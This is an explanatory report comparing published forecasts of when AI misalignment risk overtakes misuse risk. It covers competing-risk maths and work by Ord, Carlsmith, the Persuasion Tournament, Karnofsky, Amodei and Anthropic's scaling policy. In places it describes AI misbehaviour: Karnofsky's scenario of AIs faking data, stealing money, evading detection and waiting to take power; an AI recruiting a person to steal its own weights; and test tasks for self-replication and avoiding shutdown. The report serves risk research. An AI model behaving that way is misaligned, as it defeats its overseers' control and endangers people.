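# Published estimates of when AI misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk

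## What an estimate of the crossover measures

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence usually distinguish misuse from misalignment. Misuse is when a person uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance to help make a pathogen or attack a power grid. Misalignment is when an AI system acts against the people who built it, without anyone having told it to do harm. Many writers think that misuse is the nearer danger and that misalignment will be the larger one later. If they are right, misalignment risk will at some point overtake misuse risk. The crossover is that point, which can be a date or a level of AI ability.

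Forecasters, AI companies and independent researchers have published a lot that is relevant to the timing of the crossover, but few of them give a date for it. One author gives the year in which a danger begins, another gives a probability for the whole century, and a third gives a level of ability at which safeguards must tighten. Two authors can therefore seem to disagree about the crossover when they have only measured different quantities.

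### Which actor has the bad intent

The most useful definitions come from a Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the risks of very capable AI by which actor, if any, has bad intent. Misuse is when a user intentionally instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment is when the AI itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Shah and colleagues sort risks this way because keeping a terrorist away from a capable model takes different measures from restraining the model itself. They set aside mistakes, where the AI did not know that its output would cause harm, and structural risks, where harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems and no single one is at fault.

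Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" broadly. They count a system as knowing anything that one could in principle predict from the system and its training, even if the system could not put it into words. By this test, a chatbot that flatters its user is misaligned, and so is a loan-scoring model with a learned bias against minority applicants. If a system jokes about death to a user at a funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment only if nobody told the system about the funeral. Misalignment is already common under this definition, so the crossover question makes sense only for very large harms. Shah and colleagues consider only "severe harm", which they place somewhere between a car crash and the permanent destruction of humanity, and they leave the exact threshold for society to choose.

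Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Their example is a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A forecaster could reasonably classify that event as either misuse or misalignment. "Loss of control", a common heading in forecasts, is also ambiguous. Shah and colleagues would count it as misuse if a person causes it on purpose, as misalignment if the AI causes it against its developer's intent, and as a structural risk if control is lost without anyone taking it. A probability for loss of control may therefore include misuse and structural risks as well as misalignment.

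Misuse, on this definition, goes against the developer's intent, so a company that used its own AI to harm the public would also commit neither misuse nor misalignment. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), written for a general audience, covers that case because its looser definition of misuse requires only that a human deliberately uses AI for harmful purposes. But it also widens misalignment to include any pursuit of a goal that differs from human intentions, such as an assistant hacking a cinema's ticketing system to get seats that other people have already booked. This report uses the narrower definitions throughout because they specify whose intent counts, which makes them better for comparing forecasts.

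### Four meanings of "overtakes"

The word "risk" is ambiguous. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes that some authors use it to mean the probability of an unwanted event, while others include the event's magnitude. When time is also considered, "misalignment overtakes misuse" can mean at least four things.

The weakest kind of estimate concerns onset, the point at which a risk first becomes non-negligible. Someone who writes that misuse comes first may mean only that its onset is earlier. That leaves open which risk is larger at any later time. The date of onset also depends heavily on how much risk the author considers negligible.

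A stronger reading compares hazard rates. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how to slow AI development, defines the hazard rate as the probability that the catastrophe strikes in a particular month, provided that it did not strike earlier. These monthly risks accumulate. If h(t) is the hazard rate, then the cumulative hazard H over a period of length T, and the probability P of a catastrophe within that period, are

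H = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt  and  P = 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because a first catastrophe can happen in a given month only if none has happened before.

The third reading compares cumulative risks, denoted P. A cumulative figure can leave out a great deal about timing. The companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe during that time. These are illustrative inputs, not estimates. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last 3 months, so the hazard averages roughly 2.3% a month for the first 15 months and 35% a month after that.

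Two dangers running side by side need one more piece of mathematics, which medical statisticians worked out under the name of competing risks. A cancer patient may die of something else first. For each cause k, the probability that it strikes first, and does so by time t, is

Fₖ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ hₖ(u) S(u) du,

as *Bayesian survival analysis with BUGS* (2020) sets it out. Here hₖ is the hazard from cause k alone and S(u) is the probability that no catastrophe of either kind has happened by time u. The simpler formula 1 − e^(−H) does not work for one cause taken on its own, a point explicit in *Comparative Review of Modern Competing Risk Methods in High-dimensional Settings* (2025). One consequence is slightly odd: when the hazard from one cause goes up, the cumulative risk from the other goes down, although its own hazard has not changed. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking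 competing risks survival models* (2026) illustrates this with cancer deaths. Whether it fits AI depends on the catastrophe. Extinction rules out any sequel, whereas a society that survived an engineered pandemic could still lose control of its AI systems later, and then Fₖ gives only the chance that each danger strikes first.

In the fourth reading, the crossover is when expected harm from misalignment overtakes expected harm from misuse. Expected harm is the hazard rate multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be. Anyone who thinks an AI takeover (AI systems gaining lasting control over the world against human wishes) would be worse than the typical misuse catastrophe will put this crossover earlier than the one for hazard rates.

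An invented example shows how far apart the four can be. In it, the misuse hazard stays at 1% a year, while the misalignment hazard starts at 0.05% a year and doubles annually. A misalignment catastrophe is three times as bad as a misuse catastrophe.

| Year | Misuse hazard, % a year | Misalignment hazard, % a year | Cumulative misuse risk, % | Cumulative misalignment risk, % | Expected harm from misalignment (misuse = 1) |
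|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.95 | 0.34 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.91 | 0.73 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.86 | 1.48 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 5.78 | 2.96 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 6.68 | 5.82 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 7.52 | 11.22 | 19.2 |

If 0.1% a year counts as non-negligible, misuse risk is present from the start and misalignment risk has its onset in Year 2. Misalignment leads in expected harm from Year 4, in hazard rate from Year 6, and in cumulative risk not until the end of Year 8. The competing-risks effect reduces the amount misuse adds to its cumulative risk from 0.99 percentage points in Year 1 to 0.84 in Year 8, although its hazard rate is the same in both years.

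If misuse starts out as the more hazardous risk, the cumulative crossover always comes after the hazard-rate crossover, because misuse has already accumulated a larger total by the time the hazard rates cross. So a forecast that gives misalignment the larger total by 2100 implies that the hazard rates cross before 2100, possibly long before. The position of the expected-harm crossover in this order depends on the severity weight. If a misalignment catastrophe is counted as thirty times as bad as a misuse catastrophe, instead of three times, misalignment leads in expected harm from Year 1. Two people could therefore accept every probability in the table and still differ by five years on when misalignment overtakes misuse, if one compares expected harm using the thirtyfold weight and the other compares hazard rates.

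Readers can seldom correct for this using the published figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation among the outcomes people count as "doom" when they give a probability for it, and notes that there is no standard method for estimating that probability.

### Dates and capability levels

Some estimates assign the two risks to calendar years, while others tie them to levels of AI capability and give no dates. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, takes the second approach. It estimates the misalignment risk from AIs that make AI research go three or ten times as fast as it would without them, and from AIs that can do all of it. This speed-up is called the AI R&D multiplier. The paper argues that risk climbs steeply as AI becomes able to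 replace large parts of human mental work. Whether risk also climbs steeply from one year to the next depends on how fast capabilities improve.

An estimate of the capability level at which misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk gives a date only when combined with a forecast of when AI will reach that level. Suppose two forecasters agree that the crossover comes at a multiplier of 10, but one expects AI to reach it in Year 4 and the other in Year 12. Their published crossover dates would be eight years apart. Errors in either the estimate or the forecast also affect the date.

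Looking up the year when AI reaches a capability level is not quite enough to turn that level's risk figure into a hazard rate, because the figure is an amount of risk per level and a hazard rate is an amount per unit of time. Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world. Its yearly rate stays constant, so the total grows with the time spent at that level. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in ability, however long the gain takes. If a level carries a 5% step risk, the hazard rate is about 10% a year when AI passes through the level in six months and about 2.5% a year when it takes two years. Gan applies the distinction only to loss of control, but it also works for misuse, where each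 extra month gives attackers more time with the tools.

AI ability also can't be measured on a single scale. Shah and colleagues decline to name one level at which severe risks emerge because, they argue, different harms need different capabilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for its most advanced models, bases its threshold for biological and similar weapons on how much a model helps attackers with low to medium resources. It bases its first misalignment threshold on stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to use details of its own deployment. Because the two thresholds measure different abilities, the order in which models reach them depends on which skills developers happen to improve first. The misalignment threshold also marks only the point where such risks "may begin to arise".

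### Risk with and without safeguards

Google assesses each model for inherent risk, which is the harm it could contribute to without appropriate safeguards, and for residual risk, which is the danger that remains after all planned safeguards are in place. The policy's thresholds concern inherent risk, as they are levels of ability at which a model could pose heightened risk without special measures.

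Comparing a residual risk with an unmitigated one can move the estimated crossover by years, even though the underlying risks are the same. In the invented example, if safeguards remove nine tenths of each risk, the hazard rates still cross in Year 6 when both figures are residual or both are unmitigated. Comparing residual misuse with unmitigated misalignment moves the crossover to Year 3. The opposite comparison moves it to Year 9, if the misalignment hazard doubles once more.

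The mismatch is easy to make because companies have not reported results in the same way. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis of an earlier generation of models, found that OpenAI gave results from before and after safeguards for its o1 model. Anthropic gave only results from before safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google gave only results from after safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

Redwood Research calls its figures "basically unmitigated", meaning that the AI company makes no specific effort against hidden, deliberate misalignment but still does whatever is useful for other reasons, presumably including ordinary computer security. Redwood Research also weights these figures by severity, expressing the risk as equivalent in badness to a certain chance of AI takeover. The figures are therefore estimates of expected harm and are not directly comparable to another source's unweighted probability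 of a misuse catastrophe.

It also matters whose residual risk is being estimated. When Google assesses misuse risk, it considers what other public models can do, because releasing one more model adds little if the others are as capable and have few safeguards. This is a fair measure of what one release adds, but the total danger could then be high while every company's own figure is low. Shah and colleagues also note that an attacker shut out by one developer can switch to a less secure system from another. Misalignment risk can arise earlier, before anyone outside the company has used the model. Google requires its misuse check on deployment safeguards only for external releases, but the corresponding misalignment check also covers high-risk internal use.

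### Stated, implied and calculated here

Since so few authors give a crossover outright, each one needs a label for where it came from.

A crossover is *stated* when the source gives a date or capability level at which misalignment becomes the larger risk. It is *implied* when the source puts the two risks at different dates or capability levels and their order follows from those alone. An implied crossover often shows only which risk begins first. For example, a policy whose misuse safeguards take effect at a lower capability level than its misalignment safeguards implies that misuse matters earlier, but misuse could still remain the larger risk permanently.

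A crossover is *calculated here* when it requires arithmetic that no source has published, such as combining one author's capability levels with another's timeline. The Redwood Research figures can produce only this third kind, because they cover only misalignment. Calculating a crossover from them requires a misuse figure from another source, in the same unit and with the same assumption about safeguards, and a timeline to date it.

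## Risk forecasts by century and the first nearcasts, 2020–2022

The early numerical forecasts of AI risk give totals for long periods, such as the probability of a disaster by 2070 or within a hundred years. The forecasters wanted to know how large each danger was and said little about which would come first. In 2022 other writers discussed the order more directly but gave no dates.

### Totals for a century or half a century

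The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known set of odds in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He estimated about a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or something equally permanent. He put the chance of such a catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10, and from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30.

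So Ord thought unaligned AI three times as dangerous over the century as engineered pandemics. Like other cumulative figures, his odds don't show when AI becomes the greater risk, because they fit different paths equally well. If both risks ran at a constant rate, the hazard rates would be about 0.105% a year for AI and 0.034% for engineered pandemics, and AI would be the greater risk from the first year. If instead AI posed no existential danger until 2050 and its 10% then built up evenly over the remaining seventy years, engineered pandemics would have the higher hazard rate until 2050 and the larger cumulative risk until about 2059, by this report's calculation.

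The pandemic figure is also a poor proxy for the risk of AI misuse. It includes laboratory accidents and weapons programmes that don't use AI, and it excludes AI-aided attacks that don't involve a pathogen, such as an attack on a power grid. The risk from AI-aided attacks could be well below or well above 1 in 30.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) covers a shorter period and shows how he reached his total. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would do for them. His argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The right-hand column shows these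 probabilities multiplied together.

| Premise | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would, but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
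| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10%. An earlier arrival of powerful AI can't explain the whole increase, because even if the first premise were certain, the probabilities of the other five multiply to only 7.9%. At least one of those five must have gone up too.

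Carlsmith's chain of premises has a deadline of 2070 but gives no dates for the steps before it. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right, and he noted that the main arguments don't need the systems to arrive in any particular period. Under the first premise, none of this risk exists before the systems do, so the onset of misalignment risk depends on a level of ability rather than a date.

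The table also covers two sizes of disaster. The chance of power-seeking that does a trillion dollars of damage is 13.5%, two and a half times the chance of permanent disempowerment. Anyone comparing these figures with misuse would have to choose one size and apply it to both risks. Carlsmith deliberately limited himself to one of the many worries people have about AI and gave no figure for misuse, so his estimate does not include or imply a crossover.

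### Dated forecasts from the Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to showing how risk changes over time by asking for probabilities at several dates. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* in 2023. The 169 participants were divided fairly evenly between experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about geopolitics and economics.

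The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, discussed their answers in teams from their own group, joined mixed teams, and then read other teams' reasoning. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts, hoping that good arguments would spread. Because outcomes in 2100 will be known too late to award prizes, they also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. People who do well at this also tend to forecast accurately over short periods, but it is unclear whether the same is true over long ones.

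Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, the full report on the tournament, documented large disagreements between the experts and superforecasters that remained after months of debate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that one of the widest was over human extinction caused by AI by 2100, for which the experts' median estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%.

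The table below compares AI with genetically engineered pathogens. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. The experts specialize in the relevant field.

| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |

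Both groups thought AI was a larger danger than engineered pathogens over the century. Superforecasters put AI at less than three times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause a catastrophe, but 38 times as likely to cause extinction. The experts' ratios were four for a catastrophe and three for extinction. If the superforecasters are right, the crossover in extinction risk could come well before the one in catastrophe risk. The experts' figures give no such reason to expect the two crossovers at different times.

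For AI, superforecasters also estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 (median 0.01%) and by 2050 (median 0.73%). The organisers asked about pathogens only in surveys before and after the main tournament, and only about risk by 2100, so there are no comparable pathogen figures for 2030 or 2050.

A crossover date can still be calculated here by assuming how risk builds up in the years without forecasts. If the superforecasters' 0.8% for engineered pathogens builds up evenly, at about 0.01 percentage points a year, it would reach roughly 0.08% by the end of 2030, eight times the AI figure. By 2050 it would reach about 0.29%, well under AI's 0.73%. AI would overtake in cumulative risk around 2033 if its risk builds up evenly from 2030 to 2050, or around 2040 if its hazard rate starts near zero in 2030 and rises linearly.

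The exact year is unreliable, but the direction is more certain. For AI risk to be ahead already in 2030, less than an eightieth of the century's pathogen risk would have to come before 2031. The latest plausible year is much less constrained. If superforecasters expected nearly all of the pathogen risk before 2050, AI risk would not overtake it until after 2050.

The crossover is also between AI risk and pathogen risk, rather than between misalignment and misuse. The AI questions covered deaths caused by AI regardless of who intended them, so they include some misuse. The pathogen questions covered both accidents and attacks, whether or not AI was involved. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a virus, a forecaster could reasonably count the deaths in both categories. The result shows roughly when superforecasters expected AI to become more dangerous than engineered disease, but misuse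 alone could make AI that dangerous.

Some of the underlying answers were also careless. One participant recalled people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Taking a median limits the effect of a few such answers, but the calculation above depends on the differences between forecasts for different dates. The expert pathogen figures come from small samples, since only 14 biological-risk experts completed the first survey and 7 the last. The tournament's risk forecasts for 2030 haven't resolved yet, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists several that the institute will track until then.

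### Nearcasts, in which misalignment comes first

In *AI strategy nearcasting* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, stopped trying to estimate the year transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world as much as automating most scientific research would. Karnofsky thought it was hard to answer questions such as how serious the threat from misaligned AI is, because transformative AI might be decades away. Nearcasting means answering such questions as if transformative AI arrived in a world much like today's. He took the name from nowcasting, in which a pollster estimates who would win an election held today.

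His nearcast follows a fictional company called Magma, borrowed from an analysis by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within a year. They train it by human feedback on many kinds of task, roughly by giving a thumbs up to behaviour they like and a thumbs down to the rest. They can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a competitor deploying something similar first. AI already has many commercial uses, but it can't yet automate research fully or give anyone a decisive advantage over everyone else.

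Karnofsky acknowledged that these assumptions imply a very fast transition, faster than he expected. He defended them partly because a fast transition is easier to picture, and partly because the worlds where AI arrives soon leave the least time to prepare. The assumptions also affect which risk comes first. People who expect misuse to come first usually have in mind a period when AI is strong enough to help people do enormous harm but too weak to take over by itself. If AI goes from today's abilities to transformative ones in about a year, that period is short, so a nearcast of this kind leaves little room for misuse to come first, regardless of its author's views on misuse.

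The follow-up essay, *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, divides the future into three phases:

1. Magma does not yet have transformative AI that it can trust. Its main tasks are to align its systems, to keep them from being stolen, and to make agreements with competitors.
2. Magma has systems that are both powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It can use them against the danger that someone else deploys misaligned AI, and it also has to stop people from misusing them.
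3. The risk from misaligned AI is low. People and governments may now use advanced technology to seize power from others, and perhaps make a bad regime permanent.

In this sequence, misalignment dominates at the start and misuse becomes the larger problem once alignment has succeeded, which is the reverse of what most writers on the subject expect. Karnofsky implies this ordering rather than stating it, because he was setting out priorities for a company and gave no probabilities for either risk. The ordering also covers only the misuse of transformative AI that is already aligned. It doesn't rule out a weaker model helping someone make a pathogen years earlier. Some of the dangers in the third phase, such as a government seizing power with an AI it built for the purpose, don't count as misuse in the sense used here.

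Karnofsky discussed misuse only briefly and called it relatively unexplored compared with alignment. In the notes, he suggested training AI to refuse to help individuals design weapons that could threaten governments. An AI researcher had told him that such refusals might be fairly easy to train, though they also seemed easy for someone else to remove by further training. If so, safeguards against misuse could fail as soon as an attacker obtained the model itself, even if Magma had solved alignment.

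A reader raised a danger that would come before the first phase. While AI is still short of human-level generality, unscrupulous people could use it to gain power over society, and might then interfere with the companies trying to build aligned systems. This danger grows the longer AI stays at that level. It is a good objection to reading the three phases as a forecast, but not to using them as a plan for Magma's final year.

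Karnofsky described the course of a failure in more detail in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on his blog Cold Takes. In his scenario, a few years before transformative AI, companies use narrow systems for work such as customer service. The systems sometimes tell customers how to do illegal things when asked, but the idea that they might try to defeat humanity is still silly. Later systems do much of the work of science and engineering, and some of them fake data or steal money to score well in training. Developers train this behaviour away wherever they catch it, which teaches the systems to avoid getting caught and rewards longer-term planning. By the time AIs run companies and plan military strategy, many of them want power and wait until they can take it safely.

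In this story the first small harms include misuse, and the final disaster comes from misalignment. That order is not a forecast of the crossover. Giving a customer illegal advice is far less serious than a catastrophe, and Karnofsky wrote the story to be easy to picture, warning that its details were very unlikely to match the future. The story also leaves out the catastrophes that people might cause with aligned AI, such as inventing weapons with no defence against them. He discussed those separately, as things that could still go wrong if misalignment turned out not to be a problem.

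Nor did Karnofsky focus on misalignment because he expected it sooner. In Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, he explained that the risk seemed significant, that there were real hopes of reducing it, and that people underrated it compared with the question of who develops powerful AI first. The same essay contains a possible early harm from people: AI could become a powerful tool of persuasion, and cause widespread social dysfunction, before it speeds up science. A person can think this likely and still give misalignment priority, since a successful AI takeover would make the other problems irrelevant. (His later work on tripwires ties dangers to specific AI capabilities.)

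### The argument that harm on command comes first

A short 2022 essay on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, made the clearest argument of the period that misuse risk would come first. It responded to the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that had put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misalignment at 15%, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities. The essay's author thought this estimate left out an earlier stage.

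The argument starts by assuming gradual progress. Each year brings more capable systems, which a research group controls at first but which soon reach almost everyone. A system just short of true AGI, which the author called AGI-1, will come first. Unless progress is explosive, people will have time to use AGI-1, and some of them will use it for harm. The author cited image generators as evidence. OpenAI had prevented DALL-E users from making pornography or pictures of famous people, but when the comparable Stable Diffusion became freely available, users promptly made both.

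The author concluded that the 15% must apply only if humanity has already survived the deliberate use of AGI-1, which in effect treats the two dangers as competing risks. The essay places the onset of misuse risk much earlier but gives no point at which misalignment risk overtakes it. The author held instead that surviving deliberate harm was the dominant factor, and that solving that problem would almost certainly solve misalignment too.

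The image generator example supports part of this by showing that people misuse a capable system once it is widely available, and that one developer's restrictions do not bind another. But fake pictures of celebrities are not a catastrophe, as one commenter pointed out in a reply. For misuse to keep humanity from ever facing misalignment, systems below superhuman level would have to cause existential harm, which the commenter didn't expect. If that is right, misuse can begin earlier and do a great deal of damage without reducing the later risk from misalignment.

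The author answered with a harder case, in which someone tells every new AI model to become superintelligent and then destroy humanity. The author argued that a model given that order should become dangerous at least a little before a model given harmless instructions. The commenter agreed that the malicious order would become dangerous first but thought the two dangers would arrive extremely close together, so preventing the first would leave little extra time to deal with the second. Another reader sided with the author, arguing that people could use superintelligent AI to fight catastrophic wars well before the AI started one. These replies depend mostly on how gradual progress is, since the period in which only the malicious order is dangerous may last years if progress is slow and weeks if it is fast.

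Another reply disputed the claim that preventing harm on command would also prevent misalignment. To stop an AI from doing harm when a cunning person orders it to, developers need an AI that doesn't pursue harmful goals of its own and a way to keep bad orders from reaching it or being obeyed. A filter that blocks requests for weapon designs, for example, reduces misuse but doesn't change what the AI would do if nobody asked it for anything. The first requirement is the alignment problem itself, so on this view the author had included alignment in the problem that was supposed to come before it.

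In the comments, the author also estimated that allowing for the earlier obstacles would lower the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from 15% to well below 5%. If the 15% still applies to a world that gets past those obstacles, the world has less than a one-in-three chance of getting past them. The author named three ways it might not: people cause a disaster with AI first, the work against misuse also makes AI safe from misalignment, or the difficulty of preventing harm slows AI research so much that the danger does not arrive by 2070. Only the first adds to misuse risk, and the author did not say how much of the reduction it accounts for. On these figures, misuse could therefore come first and still be the smaller risk overall.

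## Time bands, safety levels and the opposite ordering, 2023–2024

In 2023, AI developers began to say publicly which danger they expected first. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave the US Senate an approximate date for catastrophic misuse but none for loss of control. Anthropic then wrote a safety policy that tied both dangers to levels of AI capability. Other writers at the time expected misalignment first, but they were mostly considering different misusers and much more capable AI.

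### Amodei's three bands

Amodei testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he sorted the risks of AI into three bands:

- Short-term risks are already here or about to be, such as bias, loss of privacy and misinformation.
- Medium-term risks arrive in two to three years, when AI may be good enough at science and engineering for people to cause large-scale destruction with it, particularly through biology.
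- Long-term risks come as AI systems gain autonomy and act directly on the world. People may find them hard to control, and at the extreme a powerful enough system could threaten humanity as a whole.

The last band has no date. It also covers more than misalignment, because Amodei included both the misuse of highly autonomous systems and catastrophic mistakes by those systems. His testimony therefore implies that catastrophic misuse comes first, but it doesn't establish which risk is larger once both are present. He wanted government testing to prioritize misuse because of its "mix of imminence and severity". Imminence must have been the deciding factor, since he thought the long-term risks could be existential.

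The figure of two to three years rests on a trend and a study. The trend is in the power of AI systems, which Amodei roughly measured by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He thought the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of 5.7 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 400 times over two years and about 180 to 8,000 times over three.

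Some steps in making a biological weapon need specialised knowledge that an attacker can't find on Google or in textbooks. For the study, Anthropic spent six months with biosecurity experts checking whether AI could supply that knowledge. The models of 2023 could fill in some of the steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei said that "straightforward extrapolation" pointed to a substantial risk that AI could fill in all of them within two to three years.

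It is hard to check how Amodei got from the trend to that conclusion. The trend describes what goes into an AI system and doesn't show how much more a model needs before it can supply the last missing step. He described the biological findings only in outline and offered senators a private briefing for the rest. There are good reasons not to publish such details, but without them outsiders can't tell how many steps were missing or how quickly successive models had been filling them in.

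Amodei also made the forecast conditional on nobody putting appropriate safeguards in place. He described safeguards that Anthropic had already added to its own models, but worried that they would not be enough, because an attacker could build a system from scratch, steal one, or adapt a powerful model that someone else had released openly. Even a model that fills in every step leads to an attack only if someone wants to carry one out and has the means. "Two to three years" estimates when the capability will arrive, and converting it into a hazard rate would require an estimate of how many such people there are.

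### The gap in his spoken answers

Amodei's answers at the hearing suggest a short interval between the medium-term and long-term risks, though his written testimony alone could give the impression of a long one. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, sums up the witnesses as agreeing that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. He was picturing an AI that would develop a pandemic virus on its own. Amodei again separated the two dangers, replying that biological risks were likely in two to three years and that the risks from truly autonomous models would take longer, "but might not be a whole lot more than that".

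Amodei returned to the subject when a senator asked about the supply of computer chips. He wanted the United States to move chip production home faster, because the frightening applications were two to three years away, with "maybe not much longer than that for truly autonomous AI", while the factories would take five to seven years. The comparison implies he thought autonomous AI could well arrive before the factories did, by about 2028 to 2030, but this is an inference from an offhand remark. Later in the hearing he put autonomous replication at "some unspecified period" after the biological risks. He was more definite about biology, telling the senators to aim to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, with some chance that 2024 would be necessary.

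On these answers, the period in which only misuse is catastrophic might last just a few years. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who testified beside Amodei, was much less sure and thought superhuman AI could take a few years or a couple of decades. If Amodei was right about biology and superhuman AI arrives at the far end of Bengio's range, misuse would be the only one of the two dangers for more than fifteen years. The two witnesses could therefore agree on which danger came first, but their answers would still allow very different crossover dates.

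Amodei thought the long-term risks were too abstract and distant for lawmakers to address directly, so he suggested that it may be best to focus on nearer risks that "serve as practice for them". He similarly said at the hearing that once a government can test models for one danger, it can add tests for others.

Some of this practice should carry over to misalignment. A company that learns to protect its model weights from thieves also makes it somewhat harder for a model to copy itself out, and an agency that can order tests for biological knowledge can do the same for autonomy. Training a model to refuse weapon requests would do less to prevent misalignment. Practice also takes time, and the short gap in Amodei's spoken answers would leave little of it. But in his testimony he asked for early tests of whether autonomous systems could escape control, alongside the biological ones.

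### Anthropic's first scaling policy

Two months after the hearing, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards fell behind its models. The policy concerns catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each higher level requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. The policy gives no dates for the dangers themselves. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2.

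Anthropic named two sources of catastrophic risk, misuse and "autonomy and replication", in which a system spreads by itself and may behave in ways its designers didn't intend. The table shows how each risk develops as the levels rise.

| Level | Misuse | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 | Can give some information about weapons, but nothing reliable enough to raise the risk much | No significant risk of self-replication |
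| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks | Passes half of a set of tasks that are simpler steps towards replicating itself |
| ASL-4 (an early guess) | AI is the main source of national security risk in a major area, or could cause millions of deaths without safeguards | Can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, but focused human effort can still stop it |
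| Above ASL-4 (an early guess) | No description | Might survive in the long term against concerted human resistance |

Under Anthropic's policy, either misuse or autonomy capabilities are enough to put a model at ASL-3. A model that did well on the autonomy tasks but was no help to terrorists would have needed the same safeguards as one that could help make a pathogen, so the policy does not simply put misuse first. Anthropic thought the ASL-3 requirements might begin to matter "in the next year or two", or by about September 2025, but did not predict which trigger a model would reach first.

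Anthropic listed five sample tasks for the autonomy test, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model sets up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. In another, it writes a program that spreads from machine to machine across a badly protected network, carrying a working AI agent with it. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. The tasks measure what a model can do when told to, so a high score shows that it has abilities required for one kind of misalignment catastrophe, not that it is misaligned.

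Although the triggers are equal, Anthropic considered misuse the larger danger at ASL-3. It wrote that an ASL-3 model would not itself threaten to break out, because it would probably fail to survive in the real world and could not get past even simple security. If a malicious or careless person stole the model, however, there would be "a significant risk" of catastrophe through misuse, and only "a small risk" that the model could survive and spread after further improvement. This is the closest the policy comes to comparing the sizes of the two risks.

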